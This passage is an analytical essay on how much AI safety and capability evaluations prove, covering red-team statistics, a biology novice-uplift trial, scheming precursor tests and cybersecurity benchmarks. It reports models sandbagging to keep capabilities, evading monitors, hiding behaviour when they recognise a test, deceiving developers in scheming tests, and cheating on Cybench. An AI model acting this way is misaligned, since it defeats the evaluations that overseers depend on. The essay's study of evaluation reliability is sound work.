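Most of this research concerns how safely a model behaves, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test is not necessarily hiding any ability. There is less evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than the earlier o3, and its deception depended considerably on the goals in its instructions, so these results may be weak evidence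 of how it behaves in ordinary tests that set no such goal.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. According to the paper, models of the time probably could not escape detection by basic monitoring. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected by its monitors when testers told it to evade them. Because the model was following instructions, this doesn't show that it tends to sandbag. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

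Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough idea of how often it recognises a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's behavioural tests. It may have recognised the test more often than that, since a model can do so without saying so. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model seemed to know that it was being tested.

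After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record alone would not distinguish a well-behaved model from a good deceiver.

### How much a negative pregnancy test proves

The likelihood ratio for a negative pregnancy test is the chance of a negative result if the woman is pregnant divided by the chance of one if she isn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of pregnancy unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that she isn't pregnant. With the 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity used earlier, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, so a negative result cuts the odds of pregnancy to about a tenth of what they were.

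A negative result is much weaker evidence if she tests too early. In Sundermann's example, a pregnant woman's chance of testing positive rises from 52% to 88% over two days. If we assume a specificity of 99% throughout, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.48 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.48, at first and 0.12 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.12, two days later. A woman who starts with a 50% chance of being pregnant would have a 33% chance after the early negative and an 11% chance after the later one.

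### How much a clean safety test proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same calculation for AI safety tests. Testers give a model prompts meant to produce harmful answers, and it produces none. Let p₁ be a rate of harmful answers that the testers would consider unacceptable, and p₀ a lower rate that they would accept. A model with harm rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of giving no harmful answers in n independent trials. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

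((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ.

Suppose a test has 520 prompts, as the AdvBench benchmark does, with p₁ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.0005. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 trials would give none during the test 59% of the time, and a model that gives them half as often would give none 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model is the safer one. If the testers started with even odds, the chance that they had the more dangerous model would fall only from 50% to 44%.

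The same clean result is strong evidence if the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. A model with the 1% rate would average about five harmful answers in 520 trials and would almost always give at least one. A clean result is about 0.07 times as likely from that model as from one with the 0.5% rate, so a 50% chance that the model is the more dangerous one falls to 7%.

In the table below, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable one. The last column gives the number of clean trials needed to cut the odds to a tenth.

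| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials cleanly | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur set the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. A clean result would be stronger evidence if the comparison were with a model that never gave a harmful answer, but only slightly stronger when harm is rare. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean trials would be 0.59 instead of 0.77.

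The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the developer needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first but far too few for the second. Kaur argues that such benchmarks are useful for common harms and that developers need other kinds of evidence for rare, catastrophic ones.

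A clean result also sets an upper bound on the harm rate. After 520 trials with no harmful answers, testers can be 95% confident that the rate for similar prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That may be reassuring for minor harms, but a model with millions of users could produce harmful answers very often even at a far lower rate.

One harmful answer in 520 trials can be evidence for a safer or a more dangerous model, depending on which rates are being compared. If the choice is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower rate, because we would expect more than one harmful answer at either rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the higher rate.

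### A useful test gives different results for safe and unsafe models

The same formula applies to a *red-team campaign*, in which an expert tries one approach after another to get a harmful result. The two rates are the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe model and against a safe one. Kaur measures the evidence from a failed campaign in *bits*, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

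Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe models to 1 in 2,000, a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence.

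If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, a failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however often the testers repeat it. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failure of the better campaign. These rates are illustrative, but they show why readers need to know how often a method breaks safe models as well as unsafe ones.

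To estimate the first rate, testers need a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them. Even a reported rate can be too high if the model under test recognises the campaign and hides its behaviour while the known unsafe model doesn't. A failed campaign then proves less than the formula suggests.

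### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a woman tests on the early day in Sundermann's example, dips ten strips into one cup of urine and gets ten negatives. If she treats them as independent, she will multiply ten ratios of 0.48 and conclude that the odds of pregnancy have fallen to about 1/1,400 of what they were. But if the cup contains too little hormone for one strip to detect, the other nine will probably miss it too, so ten negatives are little more evidence than one.

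Benchmark prompts have a similar problem because many of them are variations on the same template. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 prompts in each group and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 153. As a rough guide, the ratio for a clean result at a 1% harm rate then weakens from 0.07 to 0.46.

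Repeated answers to one prompt can also be related. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023, it collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal used for comparison, and for one of those four, about half the answers were. The 1,640 answers were therefore not 1,640 independent trials, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate from the published figures how often a single answer was harmful.

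In a red-team campaign, an expert may try 100 prompts, each based on the model's last response. Together they count as one trial, and an independent repeat needs a different expert or a fresh random start. A model that recognises a test may also follow a single strategy throughout, so thousands of clean answers may reflect only that strategy. Likewise, if the testers forget to provide a necessary tool in a capability test, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

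Even independent trials provide evidence only about prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were much more similar to one another than to the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers ask, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

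### One success and many failures

A model's harm rate is how often it gives harmful answers under particular conditions, while a capability is something it can do under at least some conditions. A model that can explain how to make a weapon but refuses every request has a harm rate of zero and still has the capability.

A single reproducible success is strong evidence of a capability. Its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance of such a success if the capability were absent. If that chance is 1%, the ratio is 100. The success has to be genuine, because copied answers and other shortcuts make a false positive more likely. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a successful test sets a lower limit on what a model can do.

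Repeated failures often prove little, because a capable model may fail every time if the test rarely brings out the ability. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't prove that it is absent. In one early test, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. After another team built a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several.

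Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for failures at about 1, however many prompts the testers use. That is right for a benchmark that would rarely bring out the capability, but too pessimistic for a thorough search. In the invented benchmark example from earlier, a low score reduced the chance of a dangerous capability from 20% to 3%. Suppose weaker elicitation lowers the share of models that beat the experts from 95% to 70% among those with the capability, and from 60% to 45% among the rest. A low score then reduces the chance only to 12%, because more of the capable models also fail.

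A low score is much better evidence that a capability is absent if the developer has removed refusals, used good tools, allowed many attempts and raised the token limit until the score stopped rising. Barnett and Thiergart object that there is still no principled way to know whether testers have found a model's best performance. Further training might reveal more, but it might also create the ability it was meant to find. Better methods may also appear after the model is released.

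This objection matters less for misuse, because testers need to find only what a likely attacker could get the model to do. If skilled testers with a generous budget repeatedly fail, that is fairly good evidence that an amateur would fail too. It is weaker evidence about a government with more money and expertise than the testers, or about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has brought out.

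## Do high scores predict the real outcome?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asked the experts about their own specialities. But METR (2026) recounts that it was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers have since tested this with beginners in a real laboratory. Others have checked whether early-warning tests for deceptive behaviour predicted the results of later, more direct tests. In cybersecurity, testers can compare results on practice exercises with results from attacks on real software.

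### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran its trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

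Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Hong and colleagues treated three as the core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

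The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they learned which group they were in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The table combines that result with the success rates for single tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial.

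| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came close, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who gave up, possibly for different reasons in the two groups.

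The main result depends on very few people. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have been ahead by 6.5% to 5.3%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Success was much rarer than that, so they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

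The non-significant result proves little here. If AI models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would still have a 64% chance of producing no significant difference, compared with about 95% if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely beforehand would still give the doubling a 40% chance. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28 and the chance falls to 22%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against these effects than non-significance alone, because the AI group did worse. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

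Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimate that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this range.) They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

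People in the AI group also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were unrelated. Someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so if AI helped a few more people to start, the AI group would probably lead at most of the later steps too. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated chance that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

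### The same generation of models at a desk

Beginners gained much more from AI when they only had to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to several AI models and others only to the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all also available in the laboratory trial.

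Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, since they label the interval that way. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and this rise in accuracy increases them roughly fourfold. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities, so it is fairer to compare it with the 3.5, which is still much larger.

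Beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%.

Models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners with AI scored 25.3%. About 83% of the people with AI tried to verify the models' answers, but a beginner who checks an answer may still reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. A benchmark score for the model alone can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with it, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

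AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. All participants had received the published paper containing the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less because nobody had to search for the method. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the overall effect. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered all the written questions, switching between AI and the internet from one task to the next. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which could have made them better at using AI than most beginners. But the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets, so there is little doubt that the models helped with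 this kind of work.

Making a test more realistic can also make it harder, even if all the work stays on a computer. *LABBench2* (2026) is a new version of the LAB-Bench questions in which models must often write their own answers and find information in files or papers. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of the original scores evidently depended on help from the format, such as a list of possible answers.

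### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected AI to help more in the laboratory trial than it did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The table gives the middle forecast for the share of each trial group that would complete all three core tasks.

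| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the true success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, their middle forecasts imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply twice as likely. If the pooled estimate of 1.42 is close to the truth, the virologists overestimated how often beginners would succeed but were fairly accurate about how much AI would help. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be chance.

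The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They regarded the trial as a partial proxy too. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to only roughly double the risk. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and many possible causes of an outbreak don't involve beginners with AI.

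### Why the laboratory results were so different

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true. The first is that benchmarks overestimate how useful a model is to a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language. An expert can also spot mistakes in an answer and ask a better question, which a beginner often can't do. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

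The second explanation is that the trial underestimated what the models could do, because the participants didn't use them well. Two in five people in the AI group never gave a model a photograph, although many laboratory problems are visible. METR adds that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This may be because people who were struggling asked for more help.

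A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often suggested the wrong DNA or materials, but their records appeared to show that nearly everyone had overcome this problem. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the DNA task, and 56 apparently requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, and the other 44 seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

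In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published a reanalysis that revised these results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The original coding counted these requests as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used the participants' notebooks to record which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

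| AI group, DNA task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not recorded | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Requesting the right materials was a marker for knowing which ones to use. All 33 people who used the right pieces had requested them, so the marker's sensitivity was 100%. But 23 of the 27 people who used the wrong pieces had also requested the right ones, so its specificity was only 15%. Anyone could pass by requesting enough different pieces, just as a student could pass a multiple-choice test by ticking every box. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this problem by requiring test-takers to select all the correct statements and no others. The same rule would have ruled out most of the requests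 here that mixed right and wrong pieces.

Under the new coding, much of the failure previously attributed to lab work came from planning. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended with the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Choosing the pieces and the method required no manual skill, and the researchers had expected AI to be especially useful for this kind of problem.

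Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a good plan in 2025 may have been more capable in general, and some of the others would have failed at the bench anyway. Participants would also have had to complete the other two core tasks, and only 18% of the AI group produced the virus.

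These counts show that many people with AI ended up with a bad plan, but they cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether AI led to more or fewer bad plans than the internet did. Newer models give better advice, but only another trial could show how much more a beginner would achieve with them. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and some might now expect higher percentages.

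### How much protection inexperience provides

People who found the trial reassuring often pointed to *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. If beginners fail mainly because they lack it, better written advice from AI won't help them much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term groups together skills that vary greatly in difficulty. They estimate that someone could learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. Learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require that skill.

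The trial gives Jia and colleagues some support. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher, but 55% of the internet group managed it without one. Jia and colleagues also cite the thousands of students who enter biology competitions each year. This evidence is weaker because students usually have teachers and working laboratories, and a person planning an attack may have neither.

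Success at the other core tasks was much rarer, so inexperience was clearly still an obstacle for most people after eight weeks. It is harder to say how long it would remain one. Someone who failed in August might have succeeded by December, and an attacker wouldn't have to stop at eight weeks.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the result of one in the next. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks, especially assembling DNA. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks didn't show that they could carry out a whole project alone. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise bad advice and already has the manual skills. METR expects this to be much harder to study, because experts are difficult to recruit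 and success at new research is difficult to define.

For these reasons, the trial's result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate, and Hong and colleagues warn against doing so. But it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, even though those models had outscored nearly all the experts.

### Early-warning tests that gave poor warning

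A precursor test is supposed to show that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Researchers can check such a test by seeing whether models that did well on it also did well on a later, more direct test. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a check of this kind on Apollo's own precursor tests. *Scheming* means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with those of a model's developers or users.

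In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor tests for two skills it thought a model would need in order to scheme. The first was reasoning about itself. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a filter was blocking, so it had to notice that something was changing its output. The second was keeping track of what somebody else knows. In one task, the model had to organise a party without letting the user find out the sex of their baby, which meant deleting emails that would reveal it. Apollo Research used these tests when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

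In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests that measured scheming more directly. The researchers gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and recorded whether it deceived those people or worked against them. Both the scheming tests and the precursor tasks had easy, medium and hard versions. The easier precursor tasks included more hints, and the easier scheming tests encouraged the model more strongly to think about its own aims and act on them.

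Apollo Research then ran 22 models on every test, 100 times each, and compared the scores in several ways.

The first comparison treated the precursor score as an alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when a model scores at least 0.3 on the precursor tests, and developers start to worry when it scores at least 0.1 on scheming. A model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on scheming is a *miss*, because its scheming score is worrying but it didn't set off the alarm. A model that scores 0.5 on the precursors and 0.05 on scheming is a *false alarm*. Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, looking for pairs that produced neither kind of error.

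Some pairs of alarm level and level of concern had few misses, but often only because few models counted as worrying. If developers don't worry until a model scores above 0.85 on scheming, for example, there are hardly any worrying models to miss. Many of the more useful pairs, where the alarm was set at least as high as the level of concern, did have misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

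Misses are especially damaging for a precursor test. Barnett and Thiergart's condition for a valid proxy was that a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one. If a model fails the precursor test and then schemes, the test doesn't meet that condition, unless it failed to bring out a skill the model had.

The second comparison checked whether the simpler skills come first. If they do, models should score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests of the same difficulty. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions, but not of the hard ones.

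Apollo Research also measured how well a straight line through the precursor scores predicted the scheming scores. It used the standard measure, *R-squared*, which is the share of the variation in the scheming scores that the precursor scores account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The values were low, though the easy precursor tests predicted the easy scheming tests better than the harder precursor tests predicted the harder scheming tests. Even this check was generous, because Apollo Research could see afterward which versions had worked best, while a developer relying on the tests in May 2024 would have had to guess.

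The hard precursor tests were useless or even misleading, probably because many of them depended on the model thinking of a single unusual idea. In the email task, a model with no hints had to suspect that its own words were being altered, something that almost never happens in ordinary work. Very capable models often didn't check and scored zero. Such a task can't give early warning, because it is harder than the behaviour it is supposed to precede. Apollo Research made these versions difficult by removing hints, so they seem to have tested whether a model would think of one particular possibility instead of how well it could reason about itself.

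Another part of the problem may be that the precursor tests mostly measured general ability. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with an independent index of general intelligence, while the scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Squaring these figures shows that general ability accounted for about 67% of the variation in the precursor scores but only about 17% of the variation in the scheming scores.

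The scheming tests may deserve some of the blame as well. A model's score on them depends partly on whether it can scheme and partly on whether it is inclined to. A precursor test of skill can't predict inclination. Suppose the precursor scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the ability to scheme, and that ability has a correlation of 0.5 with the scheming score, with everything else that affects the score unrelated to the precursors. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

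0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

and R-squared is only about 0.20. An excellent precursor of the ability would look like a poor one. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests mix the two, and it doubts that anyone can fully separate them.

The check also covered only 22 models, and models from the same company tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 22 unrelated ones would. Apollo Research calls it a research note and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The scheming tests are themselves proxies, with artificial goals and situations, so the check didn't compare the precursors with scheming in ordinary use. Precursor tests for other capabilities may work better. For example, a simple hacking task probably has more in common with a harder one than keeping a secret about a party has with deceiving a developer.

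An organisation that specialises in these tests used its precursors to assess a real model, but later found that they poorly predicted the results of its own next set of tests. It recommends that developers test for the dangerous capability itself whenever they can.

### Real software as a check on cybersecurity tests

In cybersecurity, testers can often follow that advice. Models now find previously unreported flaws in real software, and a tester can confirm a flaw by showing that an attack on it works in a private copy of the program. This may take minutes instead of months.

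Scores on practice exercises can be much less reliable. In the Cybench study discussed earlier, Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37% of passes. They point out that Anthropic had described the benchmark as saturated when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, reporting a pass rate of nearly 100% without a check for cheating. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was rare. One found it in only 0.3% of Cybench records, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts at various tasks.

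That average covers 22 models of very different ability, so it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 got a high score by cheating. But it does show that a pass rate can be a poor guide to how many puzzles a model can solve honestly. For one model in the study, the pass rate was five times the honest rate.

Finding a flaw that nobody has reported is much better evidence, because the model can't remember or look up a published solution, which are the main ways to inflate a score without the capability. The tester still has to check that the flaw is new and that the attack works against the program as people use it, since a model may report harmless problems.

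OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both an exercise and more realistic tests, and the results broadly agreed. But one model isn't enough to establish how closely exercise scores track real ability. A model with half marks might find half as many real flaws as one with full marks, or none. Once several models have full marks, we can't use the exercise to tell them apart, although one may be far better than the others at attacking real systems.

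To find out, researchers would need to take models with a range of exercise scores, give each the same real programs, budget and amount of human help, and count the confirmed flaws each one found. This would resemble the trial-level check Buyse and colleagues used for surrogate endpoints, with models in place of treatments.

Real flaws have a disadvantage that exercises don't. In an exercise with 41 known flaws, a model that exploits 20 has a score of 49%. If a model finds 20 new flaws in a real program, nobody knows how many it missed. One way to estimate the total is to have two models search separately. If the first finds 30 flaws, the second finds 20, and 10 of them are the same, then the first model found half of the second model's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 60:

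estimated total = (30 × 20) ÷ 10 = 60.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. But both models will probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. If both find only the same 10 easy flaws and miss hundreds of difficult ones, the estimated total will still be 10.

So finding confirmed flaws in real software is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but failing to find them is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A failed search might mean that the model is weak, that its budget was too small, or that the program had few flaws left to find. Published results also overrepresent successes, because people are more likely to report a flaw than a search that found nothing.

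A success also depends on the people involved. A security expert may have chosen the program, told the model where to look and discarded its false leads. The same model might find nothing when an amateur uses it, just as models that scored well on their own were less useful to beginners in biology. Testers would have to observe amateurs using the model to learn what they could do with it.

Finding a flaw is also only part of most attacks. To shut down a power grid, for example, an attacker would have to get into the operator's network, avoid being noticed and understand the equipment, while the operator's staff tried to stop them. Testers can build a practice network and observe most of these steps, but they can't attack a working power grid to see whether it shuts down.

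## How do time lags mislead a capability test?

Even a test on real software or in a real laboratory describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. hCG appears days after a pregnancy begins and lingers for weeks after it ends, so a test that measures the hormone correctly can still miss a new pregnancy or come back positive after one has ended. Capability tests have delays too. People find better ways to use a model after its test, and newer models replace it before the results come out. People also keep using old scores after they stop being informative, and the harm that would prove a test wrong may take years to happen.

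### Models that get better after the test

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called *weights*, but people can get more out of it as their methods improve. They may connect it to a web browser, find better prompts, build better software around it, pick the best of several answers, or train it further on a little new data. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such enhancements without running experiments of their own. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to raise a model's score by the same amount. For most of the enhancements, it was more than five times as much, and for some, more than twenty times. Further training, or *fine-tuning*, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

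In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a model with little compute. They took a freely available coding model and used up to eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The model could make more attempts, rewrite its own prompts after a failure, or train on its own successful solutions, but it got no outside help. Its performance on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point. This shows how little compute the improvement took, but it doesn't show that the model became dangerous, because the puzzles came from a competition for high school students. Hacking also suits this kind of self-improvement unusually well because feedback is quick.

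*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested the prediction that better models benefit less from such work and found no general pattern. The choice of harness alone changed one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, and the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness on the harder tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second International AI Safety Report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training.

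Developers can try to allow for later enhancements when they test a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it tests its models with the tools an attacker might currently use. But the paper gives that developer only 25% for how well its assessments account for later enhancements. Testing with today's best tools is a sensible minimum, but it can't include tools that nobody has built yet.

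### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if it discovers a dangerous capability late. It can't do this with an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, modify and copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models have "no undo button" and warns that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

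OpenAI tried to address this problem before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it fine-tuned gpt-oss as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. The model improved, especially in biology, but on average still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a small gap on practical biology questions, where gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model.

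This was a much better test than testing the unmodified model, but it used mid-2025 methods, and people can still apply newer ones to the same weights. It also left out some methods that already existed. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a recommendation to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI did this only for some tests because it expected little further gain.

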